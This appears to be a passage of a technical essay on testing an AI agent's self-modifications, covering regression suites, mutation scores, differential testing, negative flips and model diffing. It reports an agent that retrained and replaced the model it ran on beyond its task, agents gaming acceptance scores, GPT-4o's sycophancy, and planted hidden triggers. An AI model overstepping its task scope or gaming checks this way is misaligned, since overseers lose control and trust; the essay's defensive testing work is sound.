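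Refazer's success rate is also a poor guide to how well such a pattern would work in an acceptance rule, because it was measured on edits that developers made for their own purposes, not on edits that an agent proposed to raise its score.

Language models make the special-purpose language unnecessary. A developer can put a few before-and-after pairs in the prompt and ask for the same change elsewhere, even where the surrounding code looks different. But the pattern is then implicit in the model, so nobody can inspect it to see which edits it covers. It is safer to have the model write the transformation as a small program, because people can read the program and test it on old edits before they rely on it.

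### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

Before-and-after pairs are much less useful for changes to a model's weights, because each listing would be billions of numbers and a reader could tell almost nothing from them about the change in behaviour. An acceptance rule has to specify separately whether the agent may change the weights at all.

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes what can happen when nobody has specified which edits are allowed. Irregular used an open-weights model, which users can run and alter themselves. One instance powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that translated plain-language requests into a fictional query language. The application initially got 0% of held-out queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs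 and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. Irregular did not mention training or replacing a model, but the agent had access to the weights and training tools and could put a new model into service.

The agent traced the errors to the shared model, retrained it and replaced it, both for the application and for future instances of itself. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application. Irregular also showed that retraining could alter unrelated behaviour, including safety behaviour, in every service that used the model.

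Irregular had built a system in which retraining was possible, so these experiments don't show how often agents would do it in ordinary use. They do show that the request ruled out little, since it specified the outcome but not the kind of change, and retraining is a standard way to improve a model. An acceptance rule that only compared translations with the correct ones would have favoured a retrained model that got more of them right. Irregular recommends controlling whether changing the model is within the scope of the task, and how somebody evaluates and approves the new model before it goes into service.

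### Forbidden edits and a list of editable parts

Examples of approved repairs would have given Irregular's agent a better idea of what its users expected. One such repair might have added a description of the query language to the application's prompt. But a forbidden example can show that a kind of repair is off limits, which a set of approved repairs does not do.

How much a forbidden example excludes depends on which patterns the language can express. Forbidding the edit with "saved" removed the pattern with G because the language allowed only one named function or any function. If the language also had patterns such as "any function except saved", the same example would rule out hardly anything. The agent could put identical code in a function called "recent", and the administrator would have to forbid each new name separately.

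A list of the parts an agent may edit sets a limit without any examples. For the permission check, the list might include the four look-ups and leave out the line that combines them, the function "parallel", the stored weights and the tests. A short program can then compare the candidate with its predecessor and reject any change outside the listed parts. In Irregular's system, a list that included the application's code and prompt but not the shared model would have ruled out retraining. The agent must not be able to lift the limit itself. Giving it an account without permission to overwrite the weights or switch the application to another model enforces the limit even if the agent would ignore an instruction in its prompt.

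Such a list will sometimes block a good change, and the administrator then has to decide whether to extend it. It also doesn't limit what the agent does inside the listed parts. For example, the agent can start storing answers by editing only the four look-ups, and the list would allow that change.

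## Building a test suite that protects existing behaviour

An acceptance rule can include a test that fails when a suspended user gets in, which lets it catch stored answers. To build a suite of such tests, someone lists the behaviours that must survive, writes tests for them, measures how many faults the tests would detect, and removes tests that forbid harmless changes.

### Listing the behaviours

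The list for the permission check might start with the right answer for each of the sixteen combinations of facts and the rule that every answer must reflect the facts at the time of the request. The administrator might also want the function to refuse when a look-up fails or a request has no user name.

Failed look-ups and missing names are easy to forget, and a language model writing the tests will probably neglect them too. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions. On average, the tests covered true-or-false inputs in more than 93% of cases, but missing ("null") inputs in only 34.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%. The tests scored 0.10 out of 1 for code that handles errors.

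Instead of working from the list, a developer can have a tool record what the predecessor does, so that nobody has to state the right answers. This relies on what *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls the Regression Oracle, the assumption that any change should preserve what the previous version did. But every test made this way passes on the current version, so none can reveal a fault that version already has. Suppose the current permission check treats a failed look-up of a suspension as "not suspended". The recorded test would pass only if that mistake remained, so the acceptance rule would reject a candidate that corrected it.

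Language models can also write tests that require faulty behaviour when they work from faulty code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, give the example of a Java method meant to compare the contents of two texts. A faulty version returned "not equal" for identical letters stored as different data types, and the model wrote a test that required this answer. When given the corrected version, it wrote a test that required the right answer. The expected results in tests of the permission check should therefore come from the written policy, not from the code.

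### Measuring what the tests would catch

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that run at least once during the tests. Suppose the permission check consists of these five lines:

```
is_owner = owns(user, file)
in_group = member(user, file)
is_public = public(file)
is_suspended = suspended(user)
return (is_owner or in_group or is_public) and not is_suspended
```

In the first test, an unsuspended owner outside the group opens a private file. This runs all five lines, so line coverage is already 100%. A second test checks that an unsuspended stranger can't open a private file. The administrator then deliberately introduces a fault by deleting "and not is_suspended" from the last line. Both tests still pass, although the function now lets suspended users in.

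Testers call a deliberately altered copy like this a mutant. A test kills the mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the altered copy. The mutation score of a suite is

mutants killed / mutants that behave differently from the original

The denominator leaves out equivalent mutants, such as a copy that swaps "is_owner" and "in_group", because no test of the answers could kill them.

Of eight mutants of the last line, four each leave out one of the facts, one leaves out the word "not", two change an "or" to "and", and one changes the "and" to "or". The two tests kill four mutants, so a suite with 100% line coverage has a mutation score of 50%. Three more tests kill the rest. They use an unsuspended group member with no other claim to the file, an unsuspended stranger who wants a public file, and a suspended owner who wants a private file and is not in its group.

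*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) describes a tool that automatically plants faults in access policies written in XACML, a standard policy language, for example by changing a rule's effect from "permit" to "deny". *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that test suites designed to exercise every rule can catch as few as 26% of planted faults. According to the paper, a request reveals a fault only if it reaches the faulty part, makes that part produce a different result, and thereby changes the final decision.

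Every request reaches the last line of the permission check, but a request reveals the missing suspension condition only if the user is suspended and has some claim to the file. Without such a claim, both versions refuse. Seven of the sixteen combinations meet both requirements.

A perfect mutation score shows only that the tests catch the kinds of fault that someone planted. All five tests pass on the rule "group member or public or (owner and not suspended)", which lets in suspended group members. They also pass on the candidate that stores its answers, if each test starts with an empty store. A tool that makes one small change to the last line would produce neither version, so the administrator has to plant both by hand.

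High coverage is weak evidence that a test suite is strong. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) found some suites with 100% coverage and a mutation score of 4%. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), the correlation between line coverage and mutation score was 0.11, and suites with more tests tended to have lower mutation scores.

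Mutation score is only a stand-in for the ability to detect real faults. Zhao and colleagues examined how well it predicts that ability, using over 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 methods with known bugs. When the models worked from correct code, the models whose tests had higher mutation scores also had tests that detected more of the real bugs (a correlation of 0.86). Branch coverage, the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests take, predicted detection equally well. But both measures were poor predictors among suites from the same model, and when the models worked from faulty code, coverage was a poor predictor in both comparisons. The scores therefore seem more useful for choosing a model to write the tests than for judging a particular suite.

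### A trial on an agent's own code

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Small but Mighty*, measured how well test suites catch the kinds of change an agent might make to itself. They used eight modules of mini-swe-agent, a coding agent whose scaffold is a few hundred lines of Python. They gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, a module and an instruction for revising it. The 32 instructions formed 16 pairs of similar instructions, one that would preserve the module's behaviour and one that would change it. In one pair, both instructions were to save a function's results. The safe instruction applied to a function that depends only on its inputs, and the other applied to a function that reads something changeable, such as a clock or a file. The permission check's stored answers are a fault of the second kind.

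GPT-5.4 wrote 512 revisions, 64 for each module. After two annotators checked whether each revision did what its instruction intended, 470 remained. Of these, 217 changed their module's behaviour and 253 preserved it. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, so some of the labels are debatable.

The acceptance rule rejected a revision if the suite passed on the original module and failed on the revised one. Cheng and colleagues compared the repository's own tests with suites from TeSearch, their search program. TeSearch has a language model write a suite, measures its line coverage and mutation score, and shows the model which lines no test ran and which mutants survived. The model then writes another suite. TeSearch keeps the best suites of each size and at the end returns the one with the highest product of coverage and mutation score, choosing the smallest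 if several tie.

The repository's tests rejected 25.3% of the behaviour-changing revisions, and TeSearch's suites rejected 59.9%. TeSearch's suites also rejected ten of the 253 harmless revisions, a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, while the repository's tests rejected none. A decision took 3.5 seconds with TeSearch's suites and 5.9 seconds with the repository's tests.

| Part of the agent | Behaviour-changing revisions | Rejected by repository's tests | Rejected by TeSearch's suite | TeSearch's false alarms |
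|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main loop | 17 | 52.9% | 58.8% | 2 of 41 |
| Running commands | 25 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 2 of 31 |
| Reading tool calls | 29 | 27.6% | 55.2% | 1 of 34 |
| Reading actions written as text | 25 | 4.0% | 56.0% | 1 of 35 |
| Placing cache markers in prompts | 29 | 17.2% | 41.4% | 1 of 26 |
| Turning messages into plain text | 35 | 5.7% | 60.0% | 1 of 25 |
| Calling the language model | 38 | 2.6% | 42.1% | 2 of 25 |
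| Merging settings | 19 | 57.9% | 94.7% | 0 of 36 |

The difference was small in the main loop and very large in some modules that handle text going to or from the language model. Cheng and colleagues explain that the repository's tests check whether a module does its job, while TeSearch's suites also check details such as a separator, a default value or which error appears. Such details can matter a great deal to an agent. For example, one behaviour-changing revision read the clock only once, when the program loaded, so every later message to the model carried that same time.

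TeSearch did much better on planted faults. The suites it produced with GPT-5.4 killed 92% of mutants in a separate set of 129 modules. The modules are different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that mutants are easier to detect than the changes an agent would make.

A detection rate of 59.9% gives little protection over a series of changes. If ten behaviour-changing edits arrive, and the suite catches each one independently with that probability, the chance of catching all ten is

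0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. On average, four of the ten get through. For a 95% chance of stopping all ten, the suite would have to catch 99.5% of such edits. Edits by the same agent may well resemble each other, in which case the suite will tend to catch them all or miss them all. That raises the chance of stopping all ten, though never above 59.9%, and it also raises the chance of stopping none. And these edits came from fixed instructions, whereas an agent that searches for a higher score may find more of the edits its tests miss.

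Fewer regressions reach the suite if the agent runs the relevant tests before it proposes a change. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave a small coding model a map of which tests to run for each source file. The share of previously passing tests that the model's changes broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. Telling the model to write tests first, without giving it the map, raised that share to 9.94%. The map did not lower the share of changes that broke at least one test, so the gain came from fewer large breakages. The experiment covered only 100 tasks, and larger models may respond differently.

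### Tests that forbid harmless changes

A 4.0% false-alarm rate is low, but over ten harmless changes it gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong rejection. Badly written tests can have a much higher rate. If a test of the permission check requires the look-ups to finish in a fixed order, it may reject the approved edit that runs them in parallel, even though the answers are the same. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in tests that language models wrote, such as requiring a certain number of calls to a function or a particular order of items in a collection.

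Tests written by people have this fault too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from a set of 500 that engineers had already screened. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks, and in 35.5% of them the tests enforced specific implementation details. One task's tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. The rate of flaws across all 500 tasks is presumably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently.

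OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Many of the tests were too strict because developers had written them to check one specific change. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. An acceptance rule that scores candidates on such tasks may select an agent that guesses the names the tests require over one that writes equally good code with different names.

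To find overly strict tests, a tester can run the suite on changes known to be harmless, such as the parallel look-ups or a renamed variable. A test that fails on one of them should usually check the result instead of the method. But the administrator might reasonably keep some strict tests. For example, a test that requires a fresh look-up of the suspension at every request would rule out stored answers, even in a safe version that clears the store whenever the administrator suspends someone.

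### Deciding which behaviour is intended

When a test fails, someone has to decide whether the candidate is wrong or the test is out of date. Becker and colleagues generate tests that pass on the existing code and fail on a proposed change, then ask engineers whether the new behaviour is intended. In autumn 2025, engineers reviewed 41 of these test failures and confirmed eight as faults, four of which would have caused serious failures. Most of the test failures they reviewed were therefore reasons to ask whether a change was intended rather than proof of a fault, even though people had already picked out the most suspicious ones.

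Meta's engineers could dismiss a false alarm within minutes, without reading the test, because the message described the change in behaviour. For the permission check, the message might be that a suspended user used to be refused the file and now gets it. An administrator can judge whether that change was intended without reading code. The agent could also judge this, but if its score depends on getting changes accepted, it has an incentive to call every change intended.

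### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's staff made the update, so it was not a self-modification, but it required the same decision about whether a new version should replace the old one.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or trying to please the user. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

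Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests and tried the model on a small number of users. The tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, although some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so staff changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

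None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The user trial was a poor substitute for such a test, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers and had also influenced the training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

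OpenAI might have exposed the gap with a planted fault, by instructing a copy of the older model to flatter users and then running the release tests on it. If the copy had passed, staff would have known they needed another test. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the measured results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement.

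## Comparing the new version with its predecessor

None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy. Testers can sometimes find a change that nobody wrote a test for by using differential testing, which means running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes using this method at the computer maker Digital to find faults in C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions.

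The method reduces the need for an oracle. To work out the correct output of a long, randomly generated program, a person would have to follow every step the computer takes, which is hopeless for millions of programs. McKeeman instead gave each program to several compilers and examined only the cases where their results differed. For a self-modification, the tester compares the candidate with its predecessor, which serves as the oracle. The predecessor's answers may be wrong, but the comparison still shows which answers the modification would change.

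### From inputs to a decision

The tester first chooses inputs, and random ones often test very little. Compilers given random characters rarely got past the stage that reads symbols and reports errors, so McKeeman's team improved its generators step by step until they produced valid programs that ran and printed the values of their variables. For the permission check, the inputs should be sequences that mix requests with changes to users' permissions. The tester then runs both versions on each input from the same starting state and records the outputs.

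One fault can cause thousands of differences, so the next step is to group them, which is easier if the inputs are shortened first. McKeeman's software tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement, and kept each one that left the problem in place. It typically cut programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines. Suppose the two versions of the permission check disagree on a recorded log of 300 events. Deleting events one at a time in the same way might leave three: a user opens a file, the administrator suspends the user, and the user requests the file again. If 50 other logs shrink to the same three events, all 51 disagreements probably come from one fault.

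The tester then sorts the groups into intended, harmless and harmful differences. The candidate answers repeated requests faster, which is intended. Slightly different wording in an error message would be harmless. The harmful differences are the candidate's out-of-date answers, which form two groups. Sometimes it lets in someone the predecessor refuses, and sometimes it refuses someone who has just gained access, which is less dangerous but still wrong under the policy.

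Finally, the acceptance rule determines from the sorted groups whether to accept the candidate. Storing answers should change only how long the check takes, so a single harmful group is enough to reject the candidate. A change meant to improve the agent's work, however, will alter many outputs, and someone has to judge whether the new ones are better.

Gulzar, Zhu and Han (2019), in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, surveyed 117 engineers at Google, where hundreds of teams use differential tests. One engineer praised the tests for finding "completely unexpected things that you cannot think of". Others found it hard to tell good differences from bad ones, and 66 complained that the tests take too long.

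### Running both versions on live requests

GitHub, which hosts software projects, used this method when it rewrote the code that controls access to them. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes the tool it built to do this. At each permission check, Scientist runs the old and new code in random order, returns the old code's answer and records any difference. Users therefore never receive a wrong answer from the new code. Developers investigate the differences, correct the cause and repeat the comparison until the two versions agree. The new code was usually at fault, but sometimes the old code or the data was.

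GitHub warns against using Scientist on code that changes anything the old version depends on, such as a shared database. The candidate that stores answers writes data, so it needs a store that the predecessor never reads. If it has one, Scientist records a disagreement the next time a suspended user requests a stored file, and the predecessor still refuses the user.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) did the same on a far larger scale when it replaced the engine that decides, about a billion times a second, whether to allow requests to its services. The team wrote a formal specification of the old engine's behaviour and proved that the new engine met it (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*). Because the specification itself could be wrong, they also compared the two engines. Laboratory tests revealed 13 differences between an early specification and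 the old engine.

In 2023 the team ran the new engine in the background on live requests, starting with 0.1% and gradually increasing to 100%. This exposed seven more differences. One arose because the team had ignored milliseconds in dates, reasoning that changes to a policy take seconds to spread. The old engine kept the milliseconds, and occasionally this changed whether a request was allowed. The eighth version of the new engine agreed with the old one on 10¹⁵ live decisions. AWS launched it in 2024, then ran the old engine in the background for another month and found no differences.

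This is good evidence for comparing versions on live requests, because neither the proofs nor the laboratory tests had revealed the seven differences. But few systems have that much traffic, and an agent may propose changes too quickly for such a long trial. AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, so trying them one after another would leave about two hours for each.

Agents that carry out long tasks are also harder to compare than permission checks, because once two versions choose different actions, they face different situations. The tester can put both versions in the same recorded situation at every step and compare only their next actions, but this misses mistakes that build up over several steps. Running each version to the end of the task in its own copy of the environment can catch those mistakes, if the tester can make an accurate copy.

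### Gains that hide losses

If the tester has the correct answers, the comparison can also show how many questions the predecessor answered correctly but the candidate gets wrong. Suppose the predecessor answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the candidate answers 840. The candidate may have fixed 40 answers and broken none, or fixed 100 and broken 60. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, calls a broken answer a negative flip and a fixed answer a positive flip.

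The negative flip rate has two definitions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide the negative flips by the number of answers the predecessor got right:

60 / 800 = 7.5%

*Positive-Congruent Training* divides the 60 negative flips by all 1,000 questions, which gives 6%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a third measure, the share of the candidate's errors that are negative flips, which is 60 out of 160, or 37.5%. A candidate that also scored 840 but broke nothing would get zero on all three measures.

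To find the flips, an oracle only has to judge the cases where the two versions disagree, rather than all 1,000, because every flip is a disagreement. In the case with 60 negative and 100 positive flips, both versions are wrong on the other 100 of the candidate's 160 errors. They may give different wrong answers on any of these 100, so there are between 160 and 260 disagreements to judge.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found negative flips throughout GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. Sheng and Lu looked for them in more recent models. They compared six pairs of open-weights models, of which five were ordinary updates within a family and one was a much larger jump, from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Some of their results for the ordinary updates are:

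| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MBPP (short programs) | +8.5 | 29 of 248 (11.7%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
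| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

Some of these losses are probably less serious than they look. On MMLU-Pro, the models had to answer without any working, and the older versions were right only 28% to 42% of the time. Many of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses, so a newer version that misses those questions hasn't necessarily lost an ability. Luck is a less likely explanation for the losses on programming tasks, because it is very hard to write a correct program by guessing.

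Sheng and Lu then looked for signals that could predict a flip without using the correct answer. One was the new model's confidence in its answer, and others measured how differently the two versions rated the same text. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so a useless signal scores 0.5.

Low confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On programming and harder mathematics, comparisons between the two versions most often improved the prediction. No signal was best for every task or every update. Confidence also scored this high only when the test was limited to questions the old model had answered correctly, which a system in use can't identify. On all the MMLU-Pro questions, it scored only 0.59 to 0.63, perhaps because a model also has low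 confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

Sheng and Lu tested sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one of three cases, HumanEval, this repaired five negative flips (29.4%) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, though the set has only 164 programming problems. The same kind of signal left accuracy unchanged in another case and lowered it by 0.3 points in the third, because returning questions to the old model also loses some answers that the new model got right. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a system that had to choose in advance might do worse.

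A fallback would not make the stored permissions workable either. A stored answer is risky when one of the four facts has changed, and checking for a change means looking up the facts, which takes the time that the store is supposed to save.

An acceptance rule can limit negative flips directly, and the limit can be zero for critical cases such as suspended users. If the limit for each update is above zero, small losses can still add up over many updates. Xie and colleagues also studied how to reduce flips during training, for example by distillation, in which the new model learns partly from the old model's outputs. Distillation can preserve the old model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

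### When a version disagrees with itself

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give two different answers to the same question. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. If a tester runs it twice and treats the runs as two versions, they will find about 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 160 negative flips and as many positive ones, even though the model is the same.

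The output of ordinary software can vary too, because of network delays or the order in which tasks finish. One team in the survey by Gulzar and colleagues compared a program with itself, and the test still reported a "significant regression". A tester should therefore compare the predecessor with itself first. If that comparison produces 150 flips, 160 flips between the predecessor and the candidate are little reason for concern.

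Sheng and Lu removed the randomness by making each model always choose its most probable next word. This makes the comparison repeatable, but an agent that normally chooses at random may behave in ways the test never shows. The alternative is to run both versions many times on each input and compare how often each outcome occurs.

Suppose a tester runs each version of the agent 200 times in a situation where it meets a refusal:

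| Outcome | Predecessor | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the refusal and stops | 180 | 180 |
| Asks the user for another file | 16 | 6 |
| Looks for another way to read the file | 4 | 14 |

Both versions do the right thing 90% of the time if only the first outcome counts as right, so their scores are equal. But the candidate tries to get round the refusal in 7% of runs, against 2% for the predecessor. One measure of the overall change is the total variation distance,

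½ × Σ |p(o) − q(o)|

where p(o) and q(o) are the shares of runs in which the predecessor and the candidate produce outcome o. Here it is ½ × (0 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.05. The tester can calculate the same distance between two batches of 200 runs of the predecessor to see how much arises without any change. The measure treats all outcomes alike, so the tester should also compare the harmful one separately and use a significance test to see whether chance could explain the rise from 4 to 14.

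### Searching for unexpected differences

A language model can take any text as input, and no list of outcomes covers everything that might change. Researchers use the term model diffing for methods that search for unknown systematic differences between two models.

In an informal research update, Google DeepMind describes "diffing agents", language models that look for differences between two models. The agent writes its own prompts, receives up to five answers to each from both models, and has at most ten turns to find a difference and check it. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they aren't. They ran the agent with 50 different seeds, each of which included the prompt that starts the investigation.

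The agents found differences between real models that few people would have written a test for. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused a request about weapons, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm, while Gemini 3 Pro did not. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every answer with an extra line break, even when told not to, but its successor didn't. A program that reads the model's answers might depend on that line break. The agents also found that the successor sometimes complied with unsafe requests that the older model always refused.

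The team checked the method by having the agents compare identical models, and the agents seldom reported a difference. The team also gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as replying in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agents were better at noticing the odd behaviour than at identifying the condition that triggered it. Some conditions never appeared in the 50 starting prompts. In one run, the model was told to use British spelling whenever a prompt contained spelling errors, and the agent reported only that the two models described themselves differently.

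Comparing the two models seems to help. The team planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or different indentation in Python code, and gave a similar agent access to only the altered model. The agents that saw both models almost always did better. A two-space indent, for example, looks normal unless the agent can see that the other model uses four.

The agents failed on a version of Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained to assume that its user is a woman. They correctly reported that it gave shorter answers and was less likely to identify itself as an AI, but none of the differences they found concerned gender. The team attributes this to the model's training, which had also caused more obvious changes. That is a fair criticism of the test, but retraining by an agent can have the same side effects, which could make an important change equally hard to find.

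Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, studied the same Gemma model using a fixed set of 1,000 prompts from real conversations. They compared two ways of analysing the answers. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises the groups. The other method passes the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks that model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few inputs. It then looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

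Neither method found the assumption about gender. The fixed prompts missed it because few of them gave the model occasion to express it, and it never appeared in the answers collected. The diffing agents could have brought it out with a question such as what to wear to a wedding, but apparently none asked one.

The language model and the autoencoder did about equally well when Kempf and colleagues checked both methods' findings on 500 further prompts. Both methods found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, and a direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. The language model's descriptions were usually easier to act on, because the autoencoder tended to pick out details such as the characters that draw a table.

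They also tested a Qwen model that gave harmful advice more widely after researchers trained it on risky financial advice. Both methods detected this change. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" fitted only 3.4% of the further cases, about 17 of the 500, but it pointed to the retrained model every time. An acceptance rule that ranked differences by frequency would place this one far below the use of tables.

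Other tools compare the models' internals. If an agent retrains its model, the candidate is closely related to its predecessor, and researchers already have tools for comparing such models. Models with different architectures are harder to compare. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method for comparing them, which would matter if an agent replaced its model with one from another developer.

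The method builds on the crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features to describe the internal activity of both models. An ordinary crosscoder tends to match features across the models even when one has no real counterpart. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the paper behind the method, therefore reserves some features for each model and shares the rest between them. A feature reserved for one model may represent something that only that model has.

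The next step is to test a feature by weakening or strengthening it while the model writes. Qwen3-8B normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Weakening a feature that the tool had found only in Qwen made the model discuss the massacre, and strengthening the feature produced pro-government statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening another feature produced claims of American superiority, but weakening it had no notable effect. The Llama result is weaker evidence because it shows that the feature can cause such claims, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

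The Qwen feature turned up in all five repetitions of the search and the Llama feature in four of five. But a single comparison can produce thousands of features, only a few of which may matter, so people still have a lot of sorting to do. Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. That is plausible, but the researchers tested the tool only on open models, not on GPT-4o.

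### Shared faults, rare inputs and real improvements

Differential testing can't reveal a fault that makes both versions behave the same way. For example, if the predecessor treats a failed suspension look-up as "not suspended" and the candidate copies that line, the test finds no difference. McKeeman could compare compilers from different makers, which had many different faults. A candidate usually keeps most of its predecessor's code or weights, so the two are likely to share far more faults than those compilers did.

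Finding a fault that both versions share requires another source of correct answers, such as the written policy. Chakarov and colleagues proved 52 properties of their specification, including that a rule forbidding a request overrides every rule allowing it. If the old engine had broken one of these properties and the specification had copied the fault, the proof would have failed, even though the two engines agreed.

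Agreement is also weak evidence about inputs that nobody tried. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can settle the question for every pair of programs. Any practical search will therefore miss some differences. Suppose one live request in a million comes from a suspended user whose permission is still in the store. A comparison on 100,000 requests would miss the candidate's fault about 90% of the time:

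(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

The tester can do much better by taking a recorded log and adding suspensions between repeated requests, but only after realising that suspensions matter.

A rule that allowed no disagreements with the predecessor would reject a candidate that corrected one of the predecessor's mistakes. Tests recorded from the predecessor have the same problem.

GitHub's tool lets developers list known differences to ignore. Before the comparison, the administrator could similarly write an exception that lets the candidate refuse requests the predecessor allows, but only when the suspension look-up has failed. A candidate that handles failed look-ups correctly would then get through. Exceptions need maintenance because an old one can hide a new fault, and one of the Google engineers in the survey complained that no standard tool made them expire. The agent shouldn't write the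 exceptions, because one that covered all repeated requests would hide every answer that its store gets wrong.

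## Testing properties that relate several runs

Suppose the agent proposes another change to its permission check, this time to make refusals more helpful. The current version shows a user without access only the message "Access refused". The candidate would read the refused file, find the public file that most resembles it and add that file's name to the message. A comparison with the predecessor shows that every refusal now ends with a suggestion. The administrator would probably mark this difference as intended, since it was the purpose of the change.

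But the suggestions reveal something about the secret files. A user who asks for "plan" and gets the suggestion "redundancy-rules" can guess what the plan is about. No single message shows the fault, because each one is a correct refusal that names a public file. The same message would be harmless if the check had picked that file at random. To find the fault, the tester has to change the secret file's contents and see whether the message changes.

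### Traces and sets of traces

Clarkson and Schneider define requirements of this kind precisely in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A trace is the sequence of states that a system goes through in one run. A trace property is the set of traces that meet some requirement, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. It specifies which whole systems are acceptable, so it can also restrict how one run relates to another.

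The policy on suspended users is a trace property, and the candidate that stored its answers broke it within one run. A one-second limit on the average response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

The requirement that secret contents must not affect refusals is a form of noninterference, which means that secret inputs make no difference to what a user without clearance can observe. For the permission check, it is

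for all runs t and t′ that end in a refusal: if allowed(t) = allowed(t′), then message(t) = message(t′)

Here, allowed(t) stands for everything that may influence the message, such as the request, the four facts and the list of public files. It excludes the contents of the refused file.

Someone has to decide what belongs in allowed(t). Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If two calendars have the same free slots, the assistant must offer the same times, even if one calendar contains a confidential interview and the other an ordinary meeting. The administrator faces a similar choice about whether users may learn that a file exists. If they may not, a request for a missing file must produce the same message as a request for a forbidden one.

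### Why it is not enough to judge runs one at a time

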